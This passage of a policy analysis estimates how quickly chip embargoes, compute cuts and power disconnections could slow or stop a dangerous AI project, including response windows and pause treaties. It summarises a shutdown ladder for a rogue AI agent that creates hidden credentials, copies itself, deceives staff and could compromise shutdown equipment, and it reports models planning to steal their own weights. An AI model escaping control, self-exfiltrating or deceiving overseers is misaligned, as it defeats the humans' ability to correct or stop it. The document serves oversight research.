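growth rate of software = R / S^β

The larger β is, the faster the easy ideas run out. If R is proportional to compute raised to the power α, then cutting compute to a tenth reduces R by a factor of 10^α. To reach the same capability with less training compute, the project also needs better software than its rival had at that point, so it has used up more of the easy ideas.

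Let N be the final slowdown. At equal capability, T × S / g must be the same for both projects. The second has a tenth of the T and an Nth of the g, so its software must be 10/N times as good. The slowdown is therefore

N = 10^α × (10/N)^β

which gives

N = 10^((α + β)/(1 + β))

If ideas never get harder (β = 0), the project slows only by a factor of 10^α, the factor by which its research effort falls. If ideas get harder very quickly, it slows by the full factor of ten.

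One estimate, based on interviews and surveys, is that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, so α is about 0.4. A β of about 1.7 then makes N equal to 6. That is also the median the forecasters got when they ran the full model with their whole range of inputs, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. A stretch of progress that would take six months on the frozen compute would take three years after the cut. (The table above used this β for its case of frozen research effort.)

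The answer ranges only from 5.2 to about 6 across the capability levels at which the cut might happen, with the other inputs held at their medians. The forecasters also tried a cut two years before the automated coder, when humans still do much of the work. The median fell to about 5, because losing compute matters less to a lab that relies more on people.

Tracking spending as a flow, rather than a running total, matters more. Most takeoff models multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by today's software efficiency. Shrinking that total tenfold to represent the cut would make the company's best AI model suddenly worse, although the company still has it. If the total is instead left alone and software keeps improving it, the cut slows progress by half or less. This understates the slowdown, because a new algorithm doesn't improve training runs the company finished years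 ago. The flow version gives an estimate between the two.

β is the reciprocal of r, which Davidson and Houlden used to decide whether software progress can sustain itself. With the same α, their middle value, r = 1.2, gives a slowdown of 4.7. The top of their range, r = 3.6, gives 3.4, and the bottom, r = 0.4, gives 6.7. So a cut in compute slows progress least when software-driven acceleration is strongest, which is when governments would most need it to work.

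A real company also wouldn't cut everything equally. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for R&D and the other half to serve customers. If it lost nine-tenths of all its chips and stopped serving customers, its R&D compute would fall only fivefold. The formula, with 5 in place of 10, then gives a slowdown of about 3.5 instead of 6.

An embargo on new chips would roughly freeze a project's compute, as in the forecasters' comparison case. A government might add the factor-of-6 cut in this analysis by also taking away most of the chips already running, for example by cutting their power.

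### A simulation of lost compute

A 2026 simulation built on the same model of software progress shows how the effect changes with timing. Its author asked whether the United States or China could use military attacks to keep the other from building superintelligence. The calculation depends only on how much compute is lost and when, so the results are also relevant to a supply cutoff.

The simulation sets the level of effective training compute a project needs to reach superintelligence. It forecasts each country's chips from a projection of global compute growth and Epoch AI's data on large data centers, removes some of those chips, and measures how much later the project reaches the target. The author varied how much existing compute a country loses, whether it also loses the factories that supply new chips, whether the losses continue, and whether the government pools the remaining compute.

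If a country keeps building as planned, losing even 90 percent of its existing chips delays the project only a little, because each year adds more compute than the last. Losing the supply of new chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early. By the time there is clear evidence of very powerful models, the project has installed most of the chips it needs, so losing further supplies causes only a small delay.

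If a project loses existing chips along with its supply of new ones, the delay stays substantial even when the loss comes later, because a project with few chips left depends more on new ones. But a loss in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years in any scenario. In a related run, the leading lab lost 90 percent of its present and future compute along with its supply chain. An early loss delayed it by about 7.5 years, and the delay fell to six months as the loss moved closer to the end of training. Overall, the author estimates a delay of one to five years.

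A chip embargo would be most effective while the danger is still a forecast, but the previous cases suggest that governments decide fastest once harm is visible. An embargo would also do less damage than most of these scenarios, since it leaves installed chips and factories intact. But it is reversible and kills nobody, so governments might be willing to order it earlier than an attack.

### Pooling the chips that remain

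In the simulation, the target's government could also cancel nearly all of the delay from the combined loss by giving the leading lab nine-tenths of the country's surviving chips, and of all later additions, for use only in R&D. If the country has lost only its supply of new chips, pooling chips this way can leave the lab with more compute than it would have had without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan might therefore speed up the leading American lab.

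The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the American share of the total is similar, the country has the equivalent of about 11 million H100s. A government that pooled nine-tenths of that would have nearly 10 million, or 11 times OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025, which was about 0.9 million. That increase is as much as 21 months of growth at OpenAI's recent pace.

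No government could pool these chips overnight. They sit in many data centers, come from different makers and already serve paying users, who would lose their services. A lab couldn't train one giant model across all of them, although it could run many experiments and automated researchers. I expect a first round of pooling to take weeks or months and to reach only part of the total.

But a lab can get through the first stage of an embargo without the whole country's chips. If it turned away its customers, it would roughly double its R&D compute, which makes up for six months of lost growth. It would also give up most of its income, so investors or a government would have to keep paying for its data centers.

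Pooling chips matters mainly when the home government is defending the project. If that government ordered the cutoff, it could forbid other companies from lending their chips.

### What both models leave out

In both the tenfold-cut analysis and the simulation, losing compute slows a project by a limited factor instead of stopping it. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both take their software progress from the AI Futures Project. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes that project's model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's own, and for depending too strongly on how the time horizon grows. Changing one parameter could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That may not change N much, because N compares two runs of the same model, but it does change how early or late a given embargo comes,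 which mattered a lot in the simulation.

Both also assume a lab could scale down its R&D compute smoothly. The forecasters polled AI researchers on how much a lab's output depends on its compute, but those researchers have presumably never had to work with a tenth of it. Some experiments may only be informative at close to the size of a frontier training run, so a large cut could slow the lab far more than the formula suggests. The formula could also overstate the slowdown if a lab short of chips quickly learned to run experiments that need less compute.

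The tenfold-cut analysis treats AI development as one endless training run. Labs sometimes start from scratch, for instance to use a new design, and doing so with a tenth of the compute would be very slow. The estimate of 6 is therefore too low, if anything.

Neither model includes much about money. The simulation assumes that the country keeps building at its planned pace despite the losses, with the government stepping in if investors leave. Private investors probably would leave a company that couldn't buy chips, and a lab that couldn't pay its cloud bills would also lose the chips it rents. An embargo could therefore slow a private company sooner than calculations of compute imply. A state project would be largely immune to this financial pressure.

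The calculations here also assume that an embargo lets nothing through, but even a small supply of smuggled or rented chips would matter to a project that had stopped growing.

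## How fast does cutting the electricity stop a data center?

An AI project that gets no new chips keeps running the ones it has, so after a year it may be only a few months behind its plan. Cutting the electricity would stop the installed chips, in less than a second if the data center has no backup power. But most data centers have batteries and diesel generators that can keep them running for hours or days, and a site with its own gas plant may not need the grid at all.

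A power cutoff is also mainly a domestic measure, because foreign governments could cut the power only at sites on their own territory.

### Why electricity has the smallest stock

A project can stockpile chips, which work for years, but electricity is expensive to store. Power plants therefore generate it almost at the moment customers use it. A one-gigawatt data center uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, and storing that much would take about three-quarters of all the battery storage that Tesla, one of the largest makers, installed worldwide in 2024. Operators store diesel instead, and K in the run-down formula is the fuel in their tanks.

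Disconnecting a data center from the grid takes almost no time. When a power line in northern Virginia failed in July 2026, automatic breakers isolated it within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or at most a twentieth of a second. A utility could open a large customer's breakers about as fast once someone gave the order.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

An engineer who designs backup power systems says in Power Magazine that when the electricity is cut, a switch reacts in a fraction of a cycle, batteries start to feed the servers, and a signal goes out to start the generators. The servers keep computing "without dropping a transaction".

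A data center's backup batteries usually last five to 15 minutes. Diesel generators normally take over within about a minute, so the batteries leave time for a few failed starts. If no generator starts, the operator has only until the batteries run out to save its work and shut down.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. The strictest level of TIA-942, another common standard, has called for 96 hours. A conventional site would therefore run for half a day to four days without refueling. A project that doubles its capabilities every four months grows by about 2 percent in four days, so the fuel is a very small part of the total response delay.

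Refueling could extend this indefinitely, but diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt site would need about 1.7 million gallons a day, or some 200 tanker trucks, and police could easily stop a convoy of that size. A 50-megawatt site would need only about ten trucks a day.

An operator can also stretch its fuel by running fewer servers. Fuel that lasts 24 hours at full load would last three days at a third of the load and about 20 days at 5 percent. A large site would waste little fuel this way, because it has many separate generators and can leave most of them off. Five percent of a one-gigawatt site's load is 50 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of chips. That would be too few for a leading project to keep up its research, but more than enough to keep copies of a dangerous model running.

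Some AI sites have far less protection than this. Companies that serve customers around the clock need backup power, but a training run can stop and resume from its last saved state. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta would rely on a dependable grid connection, with no on-site generation or battery backup for its AI chips. Disconnecting a site like that would stop the chips at once. Backup for a gigawatt is expensive, so other companies may also leave it out of their large training sites. The R&D compute that matters most to a cutoff would then be less protected than an ordinary web server.

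### Three accidental tests in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers, and large groups of them have switched to backup power three times in two years. Line faults caused all three events, and nobody ordered the sites to disconnect. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that about 70 data centers left the grid in July 2024 and about 40 in February 2025. According to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., each event removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

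The third was much larger. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from PJM and the local utility Dominion, gives a timeline. At 7:56:09 a.m. on July 22, breakers opened on a high-voltage line after a wire pulled loose. As intended, the equipment then reconnected the line several times to test whether the fault had cleared. By 7:56:33, 24 seconds after the breakers first opened, data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts had moved to backup power.

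When the data centers suddenly dropped off the grid, the voltage rose, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts of demand dropped off. Early reports put the loss at a little over 3,000 megawatts. PJM now puts it at about 3,800, and Dominion has a similar preliminary figure. The owners moved their demand back to the grid within 30 minutes.

The grid had withstood the fault. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained that the data centers are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. Their protection settings favor the servers over the grid, so they would respond to a deliberate power cut just as quickly.

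These events are good evidence that a grid disconnection doesn't stop most data centers in the first minutes. They are weak evidence of whether the generators would run for days, because the 2026 event was over in half an hour. In July 2024, according to Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts*, the sites chose to stay on their own power even though the grid could have taken them back. Grid measurements look the same whether a site switched to generators or lost power, so a few of these data centers may have stopped computing.

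### Sites that make their own electricity

A growing number of planned AI sites would never connect to the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data center in West Texas, and that Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about two gigawatts 30 miles away. An opinion piece, *Will the Senate's BAAJA Bill Let AI Giants Outmuscle Utilities?* (Hyman and Tilles), reports that Anthropic has announced a multibillion-dollar purchase, mostly of gas turbines, for a new Texas site.

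A utility has nothing to disconnect at a site powered by its own gas turbines, so the equivalent is to close the gas pipeline. To generate 7.6 gigawatts, simple turbines that use about 10,000 British thermal units of gas per kilowatt-hour would burn some 1.8 billion cubic feet a day, more than 1 percent of American production. Nobody stores days of supply on that scale in ordinary tanks. After the valve closes, the turbines can use only the gas still under pressure in the pipe, which would probably last hours at most.

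A gas site could therefore stop sooner than a diesel site. Grid operators already consider gas delivery a weak point and have asked for better real-time information on how storms affect it, according to NAM's *Power Markets Warn FERC of Increasing Risk of Outages*.

But a gas site may be harder to cut off in other ways. West Texas is one of the country's main gas regions, so a site there could connect to several pipelines or buy from nearby wells. Chevron, a gas producer, is a partner in Microsoft's project, so the fuel supplier would have a stake in keeping the data center running. The owner can also install diesel tanks or large batteries as a reserve. Officials would have to know about every alternative supply and reserve before they could count on stopping the data center by closing a single valve.

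### What emergency powers over the grid allow

The US government has strong emergency powers over electricity, but Congress wrote them to keep the power on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity during an emergency. In May 2025 the department used it to stop a Michigan utility from retiring its J.H. Campbell power plant. *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, discusses the case.

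The department used the same authority for data centers in October 2026, when unusually warm weather had raised demand while many power plants were closed for maintenance. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, an order in force from October 13 to 16 allowed PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort before it declared the most serious level of grid emergency. The administration estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, about nine times what left the grid in Virginia in July.

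An order like this moves a data center from the grid to its own generators, which reduces demand on the grid while the servers keep running. The order therefore shows how fast the government can change where a data center gets its electricity, but the government has not used the power to shut one down.

PJM has even less authority to do so. It asked its regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), to let it connect large new users without matching new power supplies if they agreed to go without grid power when an emergency was approaching. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority over retail customers and appeared to discriminate against large users (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

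PJM therefore can't choose to shut off data centers before homes, hospitals or schools, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but he wants state regulators to write the rules.

Oregon's regulators decided in November 2026 that the utility Pacific Power may reduce or cut power to data centers first when a heat wave or snowstorm overloads the grid. The rules take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Kiến Thức's *Oregon buộc trung tâm dữ liệu AI tự trả 100% tiền điện* (2026). Texas has a law on disconnecting large users remotely. These rules give utilities a practical way to cut off a data center, but only when the grid is short of power. A utility that cut off a customer because of what its servers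 were computing would be on untested legal ground.

### Six steps for stopping a runaway system

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last resort against an AI system that has escaped control, because it is the least precise and most costly response.

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely |
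| 2. Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data-center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal powers |
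| 6. Cut the grid connection | The utility, the grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The last step matters only if the others fail. In the paper's example, a medium-sized firm has licensed a model and adapted it into an agent for hacking work. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version, so step 3 is impossible. The agent has created its own credentials under the firm's billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. It runs on rented machines in a known building and has begun to extract payments disguised as consulting fees.

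The case is deliberately moderate. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and a much weaker AI system would be stopped at one of the first steps. According to the paper, several steps could also fail together, because a capable system could compromise the shutdown equipment as well as deceive the staff.

The paper lists five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. Officials might not know which building houses the agent, or backup generators could keep it running. Several others are legal and institutional, and these matter most for timing. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could now cut the power quickly and lawfully, and that the realistic route is through the courts.

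Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that electricity law has no procedure for disconnecting an industrial site whose activity could hurt people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. Kill-switch bills, for example, would mainly require companies to disable their own software, according to a DW report.

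The legal warning is plausible, but "within the law" overstates its certainty. The June order to Anthropic rested on a disputed reading of export law, and the company still complied in less than five hours. A utility called by the governor might also disconnect the data center first and deal with any lawsuit later. But it would risk paying for the damage, and no utility has a written procedure for this. The delay would probably be a day if everyone cooperated and weeks if the data center's owner fought the order in court.

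Anyone who can get into the building can turn off the generators before the diesel runs out, and many computer rooms have an emergency power-off control that firefighters can use. Police with a warrant could stop the site in minutes. Backup power therefore matters most when officials can cut the line to a building but can't enter it, which is unlikely in the United States unless the owner resists by force.

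### A leading project is easier to find than a rogue agent

Colgan and colleagues focus on models in use, which take far less computing power to run than to train. The possible sites are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than training sites. A supply cutoff would target a whole project with hundreds of thousands of chips, and its largest buildings are impossible to hide.

Large data centers are also on official lists. FERC approved PJM's proposal for a registry of users that need 50 megawatts or more, which records each site's location, power supply and expected growth. Draft rules from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, would require owners and operators of computing sites above that size to register if the sites connect at high voltage. Large backup generators and gas turbines normally need air-pollution permits too, so state regulators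 often know how many engines a site has and how long it may run them.

A government could use these records before a crisis to list which breakers to open and which fuel suppliers to call. Governments enforcing a chip embargo have to find smugglers all over the world, but a gigawatt data center can't move, and its power line stays the same from week to week. This is a strong argument that a government prepared to cut off its own country's leading project could do so within days.

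It is weaker for off-grid sites, which may not appear in a grid operator's registry. Hyman and Tilles expect the Senate's Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act to also loosen the permit rules by letting data centers ignore existing limits on air and water pollution. They call the bill an early draft that may still fail in the House.

Getting the company to cooperate may be harder than finding its buildings. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and found reasons to dismiss each case. Data centers earn money, so their owners have a reason to keep doing this. OpenAI did stop its tests in July, but not until weeks after the first warning signs.

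### Cutting off half the sites may not slow the research

Knowing where the sites are doesn't make them easy to stop all at once, because a leading project rents computing power from several cloud companies, in buildings served by different utilities and overseen by different regulators. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes this arrangement as having "no single plug to pull".

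Suppose a project uses half its chips for research and the rest to serve customers. If the government cuts the power to half the chips, the project can turn away its customers, as it could under a chip embargo, and keep as much compute for research as before. Its research continues at nearly the same speed once the staff have moved their work.

Taking out three-quarters of the chips would halve the R&D compute. By the slowdown formula used for the tenfold cut, research would then slow by a factor of 2^0.78, or about 1.7. Taking out nine-tenths would slow it by a factor of about 3.5. Cutting power to the last few sites therefore matters more than cutting it to the first few, and a cutoff that reaches Virginia but not Texas might mainly hurt the project's customers.

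The formula assumes that work moves easily between sites. Small experiments and automated researchers can move, but a very large training run needs tens of thousands of chips joined by fast connections, and few other sites could host it. Moving terabytes of data between cloud companies and rewriting the software could also take days or weeks. A partial cutoff in the middle of a major training run could therefore do more damage than the formula suggests.

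Cutting power to a whole building also cuts off its other customers. The agent in the Brown paper shares a rented data center with unrelated companies. Some of them might run hospital systems or emergency services, which would have to fall back on their own protections.

### Risk to the grid

Switching off several gigawatts at once is dangerous for the grid. Power plants must match demand continuously, so when demand suddenly drops, they briefly produce too much, and frequency and voltage rise. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment and trigger further disconnections.

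On July 22, PJM's demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, a little above the normal 60. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. Operators also had to switch equipment at several substations to lower the voltage. One data center sent power back into the faulty line.

Cutting off a single project would probably remove no more demand than the grid has already lost without an outage. At roughly 1.3 gigawatts per million H100 chips, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have drawn about 2.3 gigawatts, spread over several regions. PJM alone lost more demand than that in July without an outage. Current fleets are larger, but a planned cutoff can be done in stages, with power plants reducing their output as each site disconnects. This would take hours at most.

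The second wave in July is a reason for more caution, because the first data centers to disconnect raised the voltage, which pushed others off the grid. If officials suddenly disconnected one large campus near Washington, its neighbors might switch to backup power too, including sites that have nothing to do with AI. In very cold or hot weather, when the grid has little room for error, operators might reasonably ask to wait a few hours.

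### Why the project can start again

A power cut stops computation but doesn't erase the model's weights, which are stored on drives that keep their data without power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The company could copy it to another site in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Training runs also save their progress regularly, so an outage erases only the work done since the last save.

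If power came back after two days, the project would therefore lose about two days, plus some time for restarting. The cutoff would have to last much longer to change who leads. In Gan's example of a rival six months behind, it would have to last a year. A government would have to keep some of the country's most expensive buildings without power for that year, while the owners and their investors went to court.

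The owner could use that year to escape the cutoff by shipping its chips to another data center or bringing in its own power. xAI ran its first data center in Memphis partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Preventing such workarounds would require inspectors at the site and checks on chip shipments, because the substation breaker would no longer control the chips' power.

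Colgan and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which an agent can copy itself to other computers before anyone has found it and issued an order. Cutting the power is then unlikely to work. If the project depends on a huge fleet of chips, the copy would be much less useful at first, because it would have the weights but not the chips needed for research.

The table shows what happens at three kinds of site if the government cuts the grid connection and keeps it cut. It excludes the time to reach a decision and to overcome legal objections, which could add days or weeks.

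| Time since the grid connection opened | AI site without backup power | Site with batteries and diesel generators | Off-grid site with its own gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Chips stop | Batteries take over | Unaffected |
| About 1 minute | Stopped | Generators normally take over | Unaffected |
| 5–15 minutes | Stopped | Batteries run out; the site stops if no generator has started | Unaffected |
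| Hours | Staff begin moving work to other sites | Runs on stored fuel | Unaffected, but probably stops within hours if officials close its gas supply |
| 12 hours to 4 days | Some research resumes elsewhere | Tanks run dry at full load, unless tankers deliver | As above |
| About 3 weeks | Large jobs may have moved | A site with a day's fuel stops even if it runs only 5 percent of its load | As above |
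| Longer | Owner may move chips or install generators | Continues only with fuel deliveries or new power | Continues as long as gas arrives |

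## What do calculations show when the delays are set against growth?

Cutting the power stops most data centers within days, but the order may come months after the danger begins. Whether it comes soon enough depends on the response window, which depends on how fast the project grows and how much it can grow before a cutoff no longer works.

### How long the window stays open

With steady growth, the window for a cutoff is d × log₂F, where d is the project's doubling time and F is the factor by which it can grow after becoming dangerous before a cutoff stops working. If F is 32, or five doublings, the window is 35 months when the project doubles every seven months and 20 months when it doubles every four.

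Acceleration shortens the window. The formula for the accelerating case comes from adding up n doublings, each taking a fraction q of the time of the one before:

T = d + dq + dq² + … + dqⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying T by q gives the same series without its first term and with dqⁿ added at the end. Subtracting the second series from the first leaves T − qT = d − dqⁿ, so

T = d(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

As n rises, qⁿ shrinks toward zero, so T approaches d/(1 − q) but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes four months (d = 4) and q is 0.7, the first five doublings take 11.1 months and the limit is 13.3 months. If the first doubling takes one month, with the same q, the first five take 2.8 months and the limit is 3.3 months.

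A q of 0.7 is a strong assumption. It corresponds to an r of about 2.1 in Davidson and Houlden's model of software progress, well above their middle value but within their range.

| Growth | Months to grow 4-fold | Months to grow 32-fold | Months to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 14 | 35 | 70 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10 percent shorter | 7.6 | 16 | 26 |
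| 4 months at first, each doubling 30 percent shorter | 6.8 | 11 | 13 |
| 1 month at first, each doubling 30 percent shorter | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Nobody has measured F, so the value of 32 is an assumption, and no experiment so far could show whether the right number is 4 or 1,000. If AI can now do tasks that take a person a working week, a 32-fold longer time horizon would let it do tasks that take a person about seven months. A project with such AI might be able to replace its suppliers, or it might still be waiting for lithography machines.

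The value of F matters a lot if growth is steady but little if it accelerates strongly. With steady four-month doublings, raising F from 32 to 1,024 lengthens the window from 20 months to 40. If each doubling takes 30 percent less time than the last, the same change adds less than two months, because the doublings after the fifth are so short.

### Adding up the delays

If the project's own government cuts its power, the delay is about 4½ months on the middle estimates: three months to notice the danger, one month to decide, two weeks to bring in everyone who has to obey (an estimate borrowed from the chip case) and a few days for the diesel to run out. A chip cutoff by the same government takes about 7½ months, because chips already sold keep coming online for another three months. If foreign governments have to organize the chip cutoff against the home government's wishes, six months of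 diplomacy replace the two weeks and the total is 13 months.

The short estimates add up to about 16 days, two months and just under three months. The long ones add up to 21, 26 and 47 months. The next table compares these totals with the time the project needs to grow 32-fold.

| Growth | Window in months | Power cutoff by the home government (½, 4½ or 21 months) | Chip cutoff by the home government (2, 7½ or 26 months) | Chip cutoff by foreign governments (3, 13 or 47 months) |
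|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 35 | In time | In time | Late if delays are long |
| Doubles every 4 months | 20 | Late if delays are long | Late if delays are long | Late if delays are long |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10 percent shorter | 16 | Late if delays are long | Late if delays are long | Late if delays are long |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 30 percent shorter | 11 | Late if delays are long | Late if delays are long | In time only if delays are short |
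| 1 month at first, each doubling 30 percent shorter | 2.8 | In time only if delays are short | In time only if delays are short | In time by a few days if delays are short |

In most rows, the middle estimates suggest that a cutoff would probably take effect in time, but even then a chip cutoff would only slow the project.

Long delays probably occur together, because a danger that is hard to see is also hard to agree on, at home and abroad. This would make the long totals, which require all four delays to be long, more likely than if the delays were independent.

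Noticing and deciding take four of the 4½ months in the middle power case. Faster breakers or smaller diesel tanks would save a few days at most.

Dividing each total by five gives the shortest steady doubling time at which that cutoff still arrives within five doublings. This is about four weeks for the middle power cutoff, six and a half weeks for the home government's chip cutoff and 11 weeks for the foreign one. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up about 1.9-fold would imply a doubling time near two months. At that pace, five doublings take ten months, so the foreign cutoff comes three months too late and the other two arrive in time.

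The same calculation can test F. With four-month doublings, the project grows 2.2-fold before the middle power cutoff takes effect, 3.7-fold before the home government's chip cutoff and 9.5-fold before the foreign one. If a project becomes unstoppable after growing eightfold, the foreign cutoff comes too late even if the doublings do not speed up.

### What a late cutoff still buys

Suppose a power cutoff takes effect when the project is two months from the end of its window, and that it removes nine-tenths of the project's research compute. Work then goes about six times slower, so the last two months take 12. In general, if m months of work remain and the cutoff slows it by a factor of N, the gain is

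(N − 1) × m

With N = 6, the two months become 12, a gain of ten, and each month earlier that the cutoff comes adds another five. The forecasters' 80 percent interval for N was 3.5 to 8, which would stretch the two months to between seven and 16. A year is long enough to pass a law or bring in reluctant allies, so a cutoff that can't stop the project might still be worth ordering.

A chip embargo buys much less at this stage because it only freezes the fleet. The effective-compute model from the section on chips gives the time the project needs to finish its planned work, assuming that its compute was quadrupling every year and that its software goes on improving 3.5-fold a year:

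| Work left at the planned pace | Time needed if no new chips arrive | Time needed if work goes six times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.2 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| 12 months | 19 months | 6 years |

Stopping all new chips delays the project by about a week if two months are left, and by seven months if a year is left. The delay would be longer if a lack of compute also slowed software research, but very little of that effect would show within two months. The last column assumes that the government can keep the power off for years, which the courts and the owners would make difficult.

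### A window that shrinks during a pause

Gan's model of an agreed pause has a similar timing condition. If the country that is behind secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and restart its own program in time to stay ahead:

detection delay + implementation delay < the follower's catch-up time

The follower catches up in two ways. Its own research covers a fixed distance each month, and ideas leaking from the leader close a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap is left. Let u be the ratio of leaked progress to own progress on the day the leader stops. If the follower's research speed stays constant, catching up takes

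ln(1 + u)/δ

months. For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to draw level, u is about 3.9 and δ about 13 percent a month.

Because both countries keep adding chips, the follower's research could go four times as fast after two years of the pause. By then u has fallen to about 1, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which AI also speeds up research as the follower improves, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

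A fixed standard for detecting violations therefore goes out of date. Inspectors who can find a secret program within ten months are quick enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later the program would take the lead before they found it.

Gan then works out how long two governments would keep such an agreement voluntarily. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond. A country caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of escaping detection falls to (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent.

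If inspectors would find a secret program at a rate of m per month, it goes undetected for w months with probability e^(−mw). To keep that probability at 68 percent or less, m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window w is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

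In this model, each month the leader takes to restart after it learns of the cheating shortens the agreement by about four months. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents cooperation altogether.

The payoffs are Gan's illustrative choices, so month 18.9 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. Monitoring also "works" only in a weak sense, because a country that cheats anyway still escapes 68 percent of the time at the minimum level. Even at the highest level both countries would pay for on the first day, it would escape about half the time. That may be enough to deter a calculating government, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who needed to be sure of stopping a secret project.

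Gan also counts the window as closed once the follower passes the frozen leader, though overtaking may not decide the contest. In one run, the leader observes a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start. The follower overtakes the leader but then has no one to copy, and the leader still finishes takeoff first.

A supply cutoff could replace the restart as the response. Its clear advantage would be that a government can refuse to sell chips without taking on the dangers of a race, as it would by restarting development. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's own pessimistic example, in which racing brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart isn't believable for the first six months, and cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

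But by the middle estimate, a chip cutoff against the home government's wishes would take 13 months, longer than the follower's catch-up time even on the first day of the pause. Inspectors and allies already bound by the treaty might shorten the delay a lot.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for such a treaty. The proposal, called Plan A, is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, wants development spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

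Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two governments would first tell the few firms that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect. AI development would continue there under a shared ceiling, pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and resume once researchers had solved the main safety problems.

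Astral Codex Ten seems too optimistic in calling the chip supply easy to control because the firms are all in the United States, China or states that depend on them. The Dutch took 11 months to apply their first equipment controls and still oppose the MATCH Act. However, joint pressure from Washington and Beijing would be much harder to resist than American pressure alone.

By the same account, the equipment needed to check what the data centers do is one to two years from being ready. If a government began work on it only when a project became dangerous, the whole 20-month window could pass before inspections started. Cost is less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox give single-digit billions of dollars for the first equipment and 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center after that. Even so, the plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at only 5 to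 20 percent.

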